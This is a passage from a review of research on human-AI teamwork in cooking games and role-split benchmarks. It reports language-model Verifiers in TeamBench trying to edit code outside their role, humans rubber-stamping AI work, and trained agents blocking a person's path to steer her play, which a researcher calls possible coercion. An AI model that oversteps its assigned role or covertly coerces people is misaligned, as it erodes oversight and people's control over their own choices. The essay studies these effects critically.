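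The same comparisons would help with Biswas and colleagues' ignored offers. Someone playing Counter Circuit alone has no one to offer onions to, so the number she puts on counters shows how often people do this for their own convenience. Games between two people would show how many handovers are normal in this kitchen. Without that figure, it's hard to say whether one or two per game is low for people who have just met, since passing over the counter isn't obvious to beginners. Carroll's group recorded human pairs in Counter Circuit in 2019, so running the software on those games may be enough for a first estimate.

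With these baselines, ignored offers could be used to test whether an agent influences its partner. If an agent leaves four out of five onions on the counter, people may give up passing them. The published averages can't show this, but the recordings should. If people pass onions equally often at first with every partner, but stop sooner with an agent that ignores the onions than with a person who uses them, the partner has affected their strategy.

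*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) shows why it is useful to compare human-AI teams with all-human teams, although its task wasn't a cooking game. People made significantly more control actions in teams with an AI than in all-human teams. They reduced their actions when paired with another person and increased them when paired with the agent. Without the all-human teams, the increase might have been mistaken for an effect of practice. The agent made about as many control actions as people did in the same role, so people weren't simply responding to a more or less active partner. The paper suggests that they were compensating for what they saw as the agent's shortcomings.

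Even this comparison doesn't show whether people were reacting to what the agent did or to the belief that it was an AI. To separate these, some people could play with the agent believing it was a person, and others could play with the same agent knowing it was an AI. McDonald and Gonzalez's simulated waiting room is a step in this direction. They also asked people afterwards whether they thought their partner had been a human or an AI, so researchers could at least compare the delivery shares of those who said human and those who said AI. But people who guessed correctly may have done so because they had watched the agent more closely, so assigning the belief at random would be more reliable.

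## Have You Been Served?: separate roles for waiter and chef

In *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*, Chestnut Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024) studied whether people can prepare for a human team by practising with a program. Getting a whole team together for practice is expensive, while a program is always available. The researchers, most of them at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, built a version of Overcooked-AI called *Have You Been Served?* People practised with different partners, then played with human partners who were new to them, to test whether the training transferred.

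### What each player knows

In the original game, both cooks can do the same things and see the whole kitchen. Here, one player is a waiter who knows the customers but never touches the food, and the other is a chef who cooks without knowing what anyone likes. They can't talk, and the waiter can only send the chef a list of four customers in order of priority, with a recommended dish for each.

| | Waiter | Chef |
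|---|---|---|
| Knows | What the next four customers like and how they tip, and what kinds of customers come later | The waiter's list, the state of the kitchen and the number of potatoes left |
| Doesn't know | How many potatoes are left, and which ingredients the chef has set aside | What the customers like, and who comes later |

A game has seven turns. The chef starts with a short preparation turn to move ingredients closer to the stoves. Then the waiter and the chef alternate three times, so the waiter writes three lists per game. Instead of a time limit, the chef gets 15 action points for the preparation turn and 135 for each later turn, and spends them on walking, handling objects, waiting and emptying pots. This removes a problem with real-time kitchens, where a program can gain an advantage by moving faster than a person.

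Each customer leaves after the chef has spent either 70 or 120 points. There are three kinds of customer and four dishes:

| Dish | Ingredients | Cooking time in points | Executive tips | Hipster tips | Tourist tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Potato | 2 potatoes | 1 | $100 | $20 | $20 |
| Mashed Potato | 1 potato | 1 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Onion Soup | 1 onion | 55 | $100 | $0 | $20 |
| Tomato Extravaganza (serves four) | 4 tomatoes | 1 | $0 | $10 | $10 |

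Onions and tomatoes never run out, but they are far from the pots. Potatoes are close by and cook almost instantly, but each scenario has only one to five of them.

Most of the money comes from Executives. They tip as much for onion soup as for a Perfect Potato, so a patient Executive can be served without using any potatoes. This is harder with an impatient Executive, because cooking the soup uses 55 of their 70 points, which leaves 15 for fetching the onion, filling the pot and carrying the soup to the table. Giving a Hipster or a Tourist a Perfect Potato wastes a potato, because they tip the same for a mashed one.

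### One round with two potatoes

Suppose the waiter sends this list. The example is invented, but the tips follow the rules of the game.

| Priority | Customer (the chef doesn't see this) | Recommended dish | Tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hipster | Mashed Potato | $20 |
| 2 | Impatient Executive | Perfect Potato | $100 |
| 3 | Patient Executive | Onion Soup | $100 |
| 4 | Tourist | Mashed Potato | $20 |

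The list calls for four potatoes and the chef has two, which the waiter had no way of knowing.

A chef who works down the list uses one potato for the Hipster. The remaining potato isn't enough for a Perfect Potato, so the impatient Executive gets nothing. The chef then makes the onion soup and uses the last potato for the Tourist. Three customers are served, and the tips come to $140.

A better chef skips the Hipster, uses both potatoes for the impatient Executive and also makes the onion soup. This feeds only two customers but earns $200 in tips. If enough points remain for a batch of tomatoes, the Hipster and the Tourist might add $10 each.

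The chef can't see which customers are Executives, but can often guess. A sensible waiter recommends a Perfect Potato only to Executives, so the chef can infer from the recommendation that the customer is worth $100. This works only if the chef trusts the waiter to be sensible, because a beginner might recommend Perfect Potatoes to everybody.

The waiter could also have prevented the problem by putting the impatient Executive first, in case potatoes were short. A waiter who has practised with a chef that works strictly down the list has good reason to learn this. A carelessly ordered list does little harm if the chef sensibly reorders it. The chef's habits can therefore shape the waiter's advice, and the waiter may carry that advice over to the next chef.

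### Fourteen chefs and three styles

The researchers first trained 14 people as chefs. Each played ten games alone in both roles, so they knew the customers' tastes and the number of potatoes.

The team then sorted the 140 games by style. A neural network reduced each game's sequence of situations and actions to two numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped games with similar numbers. Three groups fitted best. With the chefs sorted by style, each waiter needed to play test games with only two of them, one with the style the waiter had practised with and one with a different style, instead of with every chef.

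Thirteen of the 14 chefs played at least half of their games in a single style, and the other said they had tried to vary their play. The team takes this as a sign that the groups capture common ways of playing, but about three in four chefs would have reached half even if the games had fallen into the three groups at random, in the proportions the team found. Better evidence comes from the five chefs who played seven or more of their ten games in one style. The styles are probably real but loose, and the researchers didn't make the chefs stick to them later.

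The team also built two computer chefs. Both use the same planning software to move and cook, and they differ mainly in how they decide who gets which dish.

The *apprentice* imitates the human chefs. It learned from 27 games in each of the three styles, and the researchers can set it to play in any of them. It may depart from the waiter's list, as people do. One weakness is that it learned from people who knew the customers' tastes, while a chef in the real game sees only the list.

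The *heuristic* chef follows fixed rules and obeys the waiter as far as it can. It plans for the top recommendation, then adds the next one if it can manage both, and skips any that don't fit. If it has time left, it sets ingredients aside for later. Given the list above, these rules lead to the $140 result.

### Practice with a person, a program or nobody

Each waiter in the three training groups practised for 75 minutes, at their own pace, with a human chef, an apprentice or a heuristic chef. The researchers didn't tell them which. After each of the chef's turns, the waiter watched a video replay at two actions per second, so that the speed wouldn't reveal whether the chef was a program. Another group had no practice and only read slides about the rules.

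Everyone then played three games with each of two human chefs, this time without the replay. For the waiters who had practised, one chef had the same style as their practice partner and the other had a different style.

The team recruited 52 volunteers, apparently including the 14 chefs. The published statistics imply that 25 waiters practised and 33 took the test, or seven to nine per group.

The next table shows how far apart the groups were, with tips scaled to run from 0 to 1.

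| Difference in average tips | During practice | Test with familiar style | Test with unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chef minus apprentice | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Human chef minus heuristic | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Heuristic minus apprentice | 0.29 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Human chef minus no practice | – | 0.04 | 0.03 |

All three differences during practice are statistically significant, and none of the differences in the test are. Overall p-values for the test were 0.56 with the familiar style and 0.55 with the unfamiliar one. (These come from the supplement. The main text gives a different figure, which the supplement lists under the waiters' ratings of training quality.)

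During practice, the gaps probably reflect mostly how well the chefs cooked. Once every waiter had a competent human chef, the gaps nearly disappeared.

After the test, waiters who had practised also rated their practice partner for trust, reliance, adaptability and predictability. Human chefs got clearly higher ratings than either program, except on trust, where their lead over the apprentice just missed significance. The two programs got similar ratings, although waiters had earned far more with the heuristic. Their predictability ratings were nearly the same, even though the designers had tried to make the heuristic predictable.

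Chestnut Chang and colleagues suggest that the waiters were judging the chefs' behaviour as well as the results. That seems plausible, but with so few people, a real difference in ratings of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1 could have gone undetected. The waiters also filled in the survey after playing with two human chefs, who may have made both programs look poor in retrospect.

### Why the programs may still have left a trace

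The design is a good way to find out whether a partner has a lasting effect. Everybody plays with human chefs in the test, so a reliable difference between randomly formed groups would have to come from the practice. Comparing the two chef styles also shows how general the learning is, since waiters who do better only with the familiar style have learned to work with just one kind of chef.

The null result is evidence against very large effects. With an unfamiliar chef, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of human over apprentice practice runs from −0.09 to 0.15. If the scales for practice and test are comparable, the waiters didn't carry over most of the 0.42 gap from practice. But the data still fit an advantage of 0.1 or a small disadvantage. The interval for human practice compared with no practice is almost the same, so it's unclear whether 75 minutes of practice helped at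 all. The team points out that comparing practice partners makes sense only if practice works.

The group without practice is weaker evidence than the other three because the researchers added it afterwards. Its members didn't go through the same random assignment, and the human chefs may have become more experienced by then.

The replay could also have hidden an effect. During practice, a waiter could watch the chef run out of potatoes and adjust the next list, but this skill was useless in the test. The team mentions this mismatch as a possible reason for the null result, along with the random scenarios. When a scenario has plenty of potatoes, almost any sensible list works, so a waiter who has learned to plan for a shortage earns no more than one who hasn't.

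Human chefs in the test could also make up for bad advice. If a waiter put a Hipster above an impatient Executive, an experienced chef might reverse the order and save the $100. Such corrections are realistic and should matter in a training program, but they make the waiters look more alike than they are. A test chef that followed every list exactly would show the differences more clearly.

The most serious problem is that the game records only the joint score. Suppose one group of waiters learned to recommend a Perfect Potato to every Executive, and another learned to recommend onion soup whenever the Executive was patient enough. As long as the chef had the potatoes and the time, both groups would earn $100 per Executive. The tips wouldn't show that the practice partners had changed how the waiters play.

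Researchers could use the waiters' lists to count how often each group recommended onion soup for patient Executives. The first list of the first test game is the most useful, because the new chef hasn't influenced the waiter yet. A difference between the groups in that list would show that the practice partner had changed the waiter's strategy. It wouldn't measure what the waiters themselves like, though the roles could be adapted to do that.

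### When a disobedient chef is the better one

Chestnut Chang and colleagues recognise that they couldn't tell a good waiter from a good chef. As a remedy, they propose measuring *obedience*, or how often the chef follows the waiter's recommendations. A simple version would be

$$\text{obedience}=\frac{\text{recommendations that the chef carried out}}{\text{recommendations that the waiter made}}$$

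In the round with two potatoes, the chef who worked down the list carried out three of the four recommendations, an obedience of 75%, and earned $140. The chef who skipped the Hipster earned more, $200, but carried out only two, an obedience of 50%.

*Have You Been Served?* proposes the measure as a way to see how chefs use what waiters tell them, which is reasonable, but it shouldn't be used to grade chefs. It would be more informative to separate the recommendations the chef could have followed without losing tips from those that were impossible or wasteful. A chef who ignores the first kind is a poor partner, but ignoring the second kind is good judgement, at least if the chef could have inferred what the customers were worth.

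Obedience also depends on the waiter. If a chef never makes tomatoes, the waiter may stop recommending them, and the chef's obedience goes up without any change in the cooking. Someone who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that the chef had learned to follow the waiter's recommendations.

The waiter commits to a list before the chef acts, and the chef finishes before the waiter writes the next one. This order makes it easier to trace one player's effect on the other than in a real-time kitchen, where two cooks adjust to each other within the same second. For example, researchers could check whether a waiter who has just seen the chef refuse tomatoes recommends them less often in the next round, given similar customers. They would still need to compare this with waiters whose chef used the tomatoes, since people also change their advice as they learn the rules. Each game has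 only three lists, so a reliable answer would take many games.

### Collab-Overcooked: asking for help and giving it

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also divides the knowledge between two players, but both are language models and can send each other messages. Alice has the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender. Bob has the pot, the oven and the place to deliver the food. They share only a counter, and only one of them knows the recipe. The 30 tasks are split into six levels of difficulty, which require from two to 17 collaborative actions, such as fetching an ingredient for the other player.

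The benchmark scores asking for help and giving it separately. Both scores start from the *trajectory efficiency score*, which compares what an agent has done so far with a list of correct action sequences:

$$\text{TES}=\max_j\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D_j}{m_j+\beta^2 n}$$

Here n is the number of actions the agent has taken, m_j is the number of steps in correct sequence j, and D_j is how many of those steps the agent has completed in order, starting from the first. The constant β is 0.95 and sets how heavily wasted actions count. Suppose the correct sequence is to fetch tofu, put it on the board, cut it, pick up the pieces and put them on the counter. An agent that gets the first three steps right but then fetches an egg and puts it on the counter has D = 3 and m = n = 5, so it scores 0.6.

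A request counts as correct if the requested action would raise the partner's score, and a response counts if it raises the responder's own score. This avoids rewarding obedience for its own sake, because an agent gets credit only for moving the dish forward. However, somebody has to write down every good sequence of actions in advance. Sun and colleagues could do this because their recipes leave little freedom. It would be much harder in a game with a hidden number of potatoes and four customers.

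Most of the larger models were better at responding to requests than at making them. Whether a response was correct also depended on whether the request was correct, which suggests that the models seldom made up for a bad request. GPT-4o, the strongest overall, completed 94% of the easiest tasks and 4% of the hardest. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

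Ten volunteers, playing in five pairs with the same information as the models, did almost perfectly at every level. None of them played with a model, so the study doesn't show how a model affects a human partner. If someone ran the benchmark with human-model pairs, its record of requests would show whether people stop asking when sensible requests keep failing.

### TeamBench: people who approve quickly

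*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also separates roles, but mostly in software tasks such as fixing bugs. A Planner reads the full requirements but can't change any files. An Executor edits the files but gets only a short brief. A Verifier reads the requirements, inspects the Executor's work and decides whether to approve it. The operating system enforces these limits, so no one can do another role's job.

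Enforcing the roles did not significantly change the pass rate of language-model teams. However, Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times when only their instructions defined the roles, and 72 times when the system enforced them. As in Counter Circuit, teams with similar scores worked together very differently.

Even the comparison between teams and single agents depends on what counts as a pass. *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalyses some of the published runs, gives a pass rate of 35.4% for full teams and 15.9% for single agents with all the information. But the single agents often failed only because they did not file the final sign-off. When runs missing only the sign-off count as passes, the rates are 36.0% for teams and 31.1% for single agents, and the difference is no longer significant.

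The human pilot is the part most relevant to the study of influence. It covers 40 sessions with 18 people. In 12 sessions, a person worked alone. In 11, three people filled the three roles. In the other 17, one person acted as Verifier for an AI Planner and an AI Executor.

| | Alone | With two AI agents | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time in minutes | 11 | 3 | 26 |
| Median actions per session | 6 | 2 | 39 |
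| Approved by the human Verifier | – | 16 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| Passed every automatic check | 1 of 12 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 11 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that sessions with AI agents often became little more than quick approval. The times and actions fit this conclusion, which is worrying for anyone who relies on a person to catch an agent's mistakes.

It is less clear that the agents caused this. Human Verifiers also approved everything their human teammates produced, although none of it passed every check. A person who only verifies also has less to do than three people who plan, write and verify, so the setup itself explains part of the difference in actions. The last row probably understates how well everyone did, because one check depended on software settings that the researchers couldn't fully reproduce. On average, the work with AI agents met 79% of the checks and the work of human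 teams met 60%.

Participants also chose their own task and mode, and anyone who wanted to finish quickly had a good reason to pick the AI teammates. To test whether working with agents makes people careless, researchers would have to assign the modes at random, then give everyone the same piece of human work to verify and record who reads it.

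## Agents trained to influence their human partner

In 2023, Hong, Levine and Dragan trained agents to change what their human partners do, a task none of the agents described so far had, although some may have done it by accident. The agents learned from recordings of people cooking together. They then had to steer new partners, without messages, towards more valuable ways of playing, while the partners didn't know what had become more valuable. The study is an early demonstration, with ten participants and four small kitchens.

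Most earlier work on influence assumed that the other player acts almost optimally, which is reasonable for a strong opponent or an experienced driver. Hong and colleagues focused on people who play badly because they lack information or have a bias. No theory of good play predicts how such people will react, so the agent has to learn their reactions from real human behaviour.

### Learning from recordings alone

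Ordinary reinforcement learning with human partners takes many hours of play, and outside a game it could be dangerous. Training with a human model avoids both problems, but the model may imitate people poorly. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't play with either people or a human model until training is over.

Behaviour cloning also learns from recordings, but an offline agent uses the points as well. For every situation s and action a, it estimates a value Q(s, a), the discounted points the pair can expect if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards

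$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where r is the reward at this timestep, s′ is the next situation in the recording and γ is the discount factor, here 0.99. The formula doesn't mention the partner, because the partner's reaction is part of how s turns into s′. If people in the recordings tend to pick up a plate that lies next to them, the values reflect this tendency without a separate human model.

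The max in the formula selects actions whose values the neural network has overestimated. In any given situation, the recordings usually contain only one or two of the six possible actions, so the network has to estimate the values of the others, and some estimates are too high. An agent that could play would try the overrated action, earn nothing and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't test its estimates this way.

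Hong and colleagues used a remedy called *conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{rec}})\Big)$$

a_rec is the action in the recording, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is always slightly above the highest value, so the penalty is large when the network estimates a much higher value for some other action than for the recorded one. Suppose there are only two actions, where the recorded one has a value of 10 and the network estimates 14 for the other. The penalty is then about 4.0 times α. If the estimate falls to 8, the penalty shrinks to 0.13 times α.

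*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, explains that the values of recorded actions stay mostly accurate because the rest of the training objective ties them to the recorded rewards. The penalty therefore mainly lowers value estimates that the recordings don't support. Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, the agent is very unlikely to overestimate how well its own policy will do. In their experiments, their method was the only offline method that beat plain imitation on several sets of human recordings.

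### Joining fragments of play

An agent trained this way can discover a tactic that nobody in the recordings used. This is called *trajectory stitching*, where a trajectory is one recorded sequence of play. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a paper on scheduling, describes the basic case, in which two mediocre trajectories pass through the same or very similar situations and the agent combines the beginning of one with the end of the other.

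In a hypothetical example with a plate, the team earns 40 points if the agent's partner serves the soup and 20 if the agent does.

1. In one recording, a player picks up a plate by mistake, puts it on the counter near the other player and leaves. Nothing comes of it.
2. In another recording, a plate happens to be lying near a player when a soup is ready. She picks it up, fills it and serves the soup twelve timesteps later.
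3. The second recording gives the situation "plate near the partner, soup ready" a value of 40 × 0.99¹², or about 35 points.
4. The first recording shows that putting the plate down leads to this situation, so that action also gets a value of about 35.
5. If the agent could serve the soup itself in eight timesteps, that would be worth 20 × 0.99⁸, or about 18 points. The agent leaves the plate for its partner.

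The values average over everything the recorded players did next, so the value of leaving the plate depends on how people respond to it. If only half of them had used the plate, leaving it would be worth about 18 points plus half of whatever the pair earned when the partner ignored it.

Imitation can't produce this result, because no one in the recordings put a plate down to get the other player to serve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that models that imitate whole sequences of play may fail to find a good combination if no single recording contains it, whereas an agent that learns values can pass the value of a good ending back to earlier steps.

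The agent can combine moves in new ways, but each move must appear in the recordings. If nobody ever put a plate on a particular counter, a conservative agent has no evidence that doing so is useful, and the penalty discourages it from trying it.

### A plate left near the stove

For the first experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games between people, each lasting 1,200 timesteps, under the usual rules. They added five games in which one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters. The other player didn't know about the reward, which caused some confusion and therefore more varied situations.

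The agents then faced two new tasks. In *Human Deliver*, played in Asymmetric Advantages, a soup earned double points if the person served it. In *Tomato Bonus*, played in Forced Coordination, a soup earned double points if it contained only tomatoes. The researchers reused the old recordings, replacing the original points with what each event would have earned under the new rules.

Ten people, who didn't know about the bonuses, played with the agents. The team collected 30 games of 400 timesteps for each kitchen and training method. One comparison agent imitated all the recordings, and another imitated only the ten with the highest rewards. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* mentions a third, which trained with other AIs and used no human data.

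The offline agent scored higher than both imitation agents in each kitchen, under both the usual and the new rules. Science News reports that, on the new tasks, pairs with the offline agent averaged 220 points in Human Deliver, about 50% more than with the best comparison method, and 165 in Tomato Bonus, about double.

Hong and colleagues describe a moment from one Human Deliver game to show that the agent had affected people and hadn't just cooked better. The person is carrying an onion when the agent puts a plate on the counter near her and goes to fetch ingredients for the next soup. She drops the onion, picks up the plate and fills it with the finished soup, so she is well placed to serve it. The team checked the recordings and found no instance of this behaviour, but the recordings did contain parts of it, such as someone picking up a plate by mistake and putting it on a counter.

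This is decent evidence for stitching, and the plate almost certainly changed the person's next action. It is harder to tell how much of the higher score came from moments like this. If a soup is worth the usual 20 points, a score of 220 means eleven soups, but the person could have served five or six of them or the agent could have served them all. Counting who served each soup would settle the question, but only with the right comparison, because people may take over the serving even when the agent gets no bonus for it, as McDonald and Gonzalez later found in Cramped Room.

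The imitation agents also had a disadvantage unrelated to influence. Cloning ignores rewards, so the agent that copied every game couldn't respond to the bonus for human deliveries, and the agent that copied the ten best games could respond only through the choice of games. An agent can do quite well under this bonus by never serving, because the person will probably notice the finished soup and serve it herself. A simple agent with that rule would be a useful comparison, because any advantage over it would have to come from something cleverer, such as placing plates.

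Stefanos Nikolaidis, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of Southern California and wasn't involved in the work, praised the topic in comments to Science News. But he wished the team had better documented the behaviour in the recordings and exactly how the method changed what people did. One illustrated game can't show how often the agent used the plate tactic or how often it worked.

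### Inferring the partner's strategy

Placing a plate near the stove is meant to influence one of the partner's actions. In the second experiment, Hong and colleagues wanted an agent that could change the partner's strategy and notice when it had changed. They used Counter Circuit and a version of Asymmetric Advantages with an open floor plan, because players in these kitchens can get in each other's way. Soups made only with tomatoes earned double the reward.

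The agent could steer the person towards tomatoes by blocking the way to the onions, but it loses cooking time while it stands in the passage. It should therefore block only while the person is heading for the onions, which means it needs to estimate what the person is trying to do.

The agent gets its estimate from an *encoder*, a neural network that takes in the last four states of the game and condenses them into eight numbers, called z. Nobody labels the recordings with strategies, so the encoder learns indirectly. A second, very small network, the *decoder*, receives only z and has to predict which of the six actions the partner will take. The two networks train together to maximise

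$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(\tilde a\mid z)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(z\mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the partner's action ã. In the second, f(z | h) is the encoder's estimate based on the recent history h, and p₀ is its estimate from one timestep earlier. KL again measures how far the two differ, so the second term penalizes abrupt changes in the estimate. The estimate can still change abruptly if the partner's actions justify it.

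The agent then learns values Q(s, a, z) with the same conservative method as before. Standing in the passage can now have a high value when z indicates that the partner is going for onions and a low value when it indicates that she is going for tomatoes, even if the kitchen otherwise looks the same.

For training, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 timesteps in each kitchen. One player knew about the tomato bonus, while the other knew only that some information was missing. The informed players had a reason to try out ways of influencing their partners, so the recordings contained deliberate influence. The experiment wasn't meant to show that an agent can invent a tactic, and the team left open whether one agent could both invent a tactic and use it to change its partner's strategy.

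The same ten people tested five agents, again in 30 games of 400 timesteps per kitchen and method.

| Agent | How it learns | What it uses to choose an action |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copies people | The current state |
| Plain offline | Learns values | The current state |
| Memory offline | Learns values | The current and recent states |
| Latent offline | Learns values | The current state and the inferred strategy z |
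| Offline LILI | Learns values | The current state and a strategy estimate that it renews at intervals |

Hong and colleagues had to adapt LILI, an earlier method, because it assumed that a partner's strategy changes only between games. Their own method, the latent agent, had the highest scores. According to Science News, inferring the partner's strategy improved scores by roughly 50% on average over plain offline learning. Part of this gain probably comes from taking recent play into account, because the memory agent also did far better than the plain one. The latent agent still outscored the memory agent, although both had the same information. The team suspects that neural networks learn better when working out the partner's behaviour is a separate task from deciding how to respond.

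In one game in the open kitchen, the latent agent blocks the passage to the onions while the person heads for them. Once it infers that she is no longer going there, it returns to its own cooking. An agent that had learned only to block might have stayed in the passage.

The encoder's short history limits what z can represent. Over four timesteps, a cook who has given up on onions for the rest of the game may look the same as one who is making a single trip for a tomato. The estimate is therefore closer to where she is going now than to a plan for several soups. This is enough to decide when to stop blocking, but the agent's behaviour can't show whether her plan has changed. If she turns back towards the onions on her next trip, the agent can block her again.

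### Did the people change?

An agent could also score higher because it cooks better or adapts better, without affecting the person at all. Average scores over whole games can't rule this out. One way to check would be to test the agents with a scripted partner as well, one that follows its own rules whatever the agent does. The useful quantity would be the difference between two advantages:

$$\big[J(\pi_{\text{new}},\text{person})-J(\pi_{\text{old}},\text{person})\big]-\big[J(\pi_{\text{new}},\text{script})-J(\pi_{\text{old}},\text{script})\big]$$

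J is the team score, π_new is the latent agent, and π_old is an agent it is compared with. If the latent agent were only a better cook, its advantage should be similar with both partners, and the difference near zero. A larger advantage with people would suggest that it needs a partner who can respond.

Such a control would give stronger evidence than the scores alone, but it would be imperfect because a script differs from a person in more than one way. When the agent blocks the passage, a person goes somewhere else, but a script may keep walking into the agent, which wastes both players' time. The second bracket would then reflect the time lost to failed influence as well as the agent's cooking. A good additional control would be a script that gives way when blocked but always returns to the onions afterwards. If the latent agent did as well with this script as with people, momentary detours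 would be enough to explain its success.

Another check would compare the first 100 timesteps of a game with the last 100. If people gradually change how they play, the pair should earn more at the end. Earnings would rise somewhat anyway, because every game starts with empty pots. Suppose a pair serves its first soup at timestep 40 and then one every 25 timesteps. It serves three soups in the first 100 timesteps and four in the last 100, although neither player has changed how they play. A gain would therefore be informative only if it exceeded the gain with other agents in the same kitchen.

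The study's evidence is its average scores and illustrated games. The games make it likely that the agents sometimes changed what a person did next. The higher scores fit this explanation, but they don't show how much of the advantage came from influence.

The size of that advantage is uncertain too, because the same ten people played all the games. If everyone played equally often, each person played 30 games in the second experiment alone. Anyone who worked out in one game that tomatoes are worth more could use that with the next agent. This would make the agents' results more alike, or favour the agents people played with later.

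It is also unclear whether people changed their behavior because of the blocking itself or because it led them to discover the bonus, which only the agents knew about. A person who finds the onions blocked may conclude that her partner has a reason, try a tomato and, if the score is visible, see the soup earn double. She then has a reason to choose tomatoes whatever the agent does. In that case the agent has informed her, much as an informed cook in OvercookedV2 does by demonstrating a recipe. Telling a separate group about the bonus beforehand would help to separate these two effects.

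Choosing tomatoes until the end of a game wouldn't show a lasting change of strategy, because the agent was still there and could block the onions again. Unlike the waiters in *Have You Been Served?*, nobody played alone or with a new partner afterwards. The experiment is even weaker evidence of a change in preferences, because tomato soup earned twice as much, so a player who preferred onions would also have switched if she had understood the rules.

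Hong and colleagues call the second experiment long-term influence, but a game of 400 timesteps lasts only about 80 seconds at the speed Strouse and colleagues used. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) list the study among short-term methods. They object that such methods model how a person's strategy (z in Hong and colleagues' notation) changes but assume that the rule behind the change (Pᶻ) stays the same.

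People may well learn to respond differently to a robot that repeatedly tries to influence them. A driver may slow down the first time a self-driving car cuts in, but after several times may speed up to keep it out. Sagheb and colleagues tested this over more than 25 repeated interactions, with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove in a simulator. Existing methods influenced people in the first few interactions, but people then adapted and began to avoid or ignore the robot. The researchers' own method, which keeps updating its model of how people respond, maintained its influence better.

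These results come from other tasks, so they don't prove that blocking onions would stop working, but they suggest that a steady effect over three short games is weak evidence that it would last until the thirtieth. Later work, such as the team-steering method in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), extends influence to teams of more than two.

### Influence under the wrong objective

Hong and colleagues argue that an agent's influence can help or harm people. An agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but one that has the wrong objective, or is wrong about the state of the world, can make people worse at what they are trying to do. Their example is recommender systems, which can waste people's time and increase polarisation when they pursue the wrong goal. They consider giving agents a proper sense of their own uncertainty a crucial next step.

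The tomato kitchen shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose the agent isn't sure whether the bonus still applies and puts the probability at p. An onion soup takes 30 timesteps and earns 20 points. A tomato soup takes 45, because the agent spends time blocking, and earns 20 + 20p points on average. Blocking pays only if

$$\frac{20+20p}{45}>\frac{20}{30}$$

which means that p must be above one half. An agent that simply assumes the bonus exists will block in every case. If the bonus has ended, the pair makes soup a third more slowly per point, and the agent's training gives it no reason to stop.

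 For every 90 timesteps, that means two soups instead of three.

This calculation includes only points, and a person may object to being blocked even when the agent is right about the bonus. Micah Carroll, first author on the original Overcooked-AI paper, told Science News that blocking a partner's path could be seen as coercion. In Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, he accepts the tactic in a game where the agent is only trying to help the team score. He warns that an AI that blocked people's access to other places or to information could be dangerous, even if it were built to do what is best for them.

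Carroll wants people to be able to tell a system which kinds of influence they accept. For example, someone might allow an agent to argue for a strategy but not to force it on them. Players in this study had no way to tell the agent this. A player who dislikes being steered can only keep walking towards the onions, and the agent responds by continuing to block her.

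## Agents that steer teams and partners who are still learning

Hong and colleagues trained their agents on recordings of people. More recent methods use no human data, so their agents have to learn from other programs how a partner might change. Li's thesis *From Following to Leading*, which introduced ChefBench, covers both adapting to what a partner is doing and trying to shape what the partner learns to do.

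### Following a partner who changes

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes in detail TALENTS, the thesis's method for adapting to partners. TALENTS starts with recorded games between practice agents. One neural network compresses a stretch of an agent's play into a few numbers, and another uses these numbers to predict the agent's next several actions. A clustering algorithm then groups similar stretches of play, and each group becomes one *type* of partner.

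The prediction network can also act as a partner, since it can produce actions for any type. The new agent trains with these artificial partners, one type per game, and knows which type it is playing with. With a real partner it has to infer the type. It keeps a weight w for each type c, and updates the weights after every timestep:

$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,p_c(a)^{\eta},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

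Here p_c(a) is the probability that a partner of type c would take the action a that the actual partner took. K is the number of types, and η sets how strongly each action counts. The agent plays the response it learned for the type with the highest weight.

The small amount α/K, added to every type's weight at every timestep, lets the agent quickly notice when its partner changes type. Suppose there are two types, η is 1, and each of the partner's actions is three times as likely under its current type as under the other. Without this amount, the other type's weight would be practically zero after 100 timesteps. If the partner then switched, the two weights would take another 100 timesteps to become equal. With α at 0.05, no weight falls below 0.025, and the new type takes the lead after at most four timesteps.

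The team tested this with programmed partners, replacing the partner halfway through the game with one that had different preferences. A version of the agent without the α/K term failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds, one each with TALENTS, GAMMA and a simpler agent. GAMMA also trains with artificial partners but doesn't sort them into types, while the simpler agent trained with the original pool of practice agents. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both. People also rated it higher than the simpler agent for trust and for how fluently the team worked. The published statistics imply that about 86 people's scores and 64 people's ratings remained after exclusions.

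TALENTS has little opportunity to learn how to change a partner's strategy, because each practice partner keeps its type for the whole game. But if it has left a partner with only dishes to wash, it will classify them as someone who washes dishes and keep leaving them that job, because its reward counts only the team's points.

The researchers gave people questionnaires after each round but didn't test how they played afterwards with a common partner. The weights could help, since they record which type a person resembled at each moment. Calculating them for games with all three agents would show whether people changed type more often with some agents than with others.

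### Practising with partners who adapt

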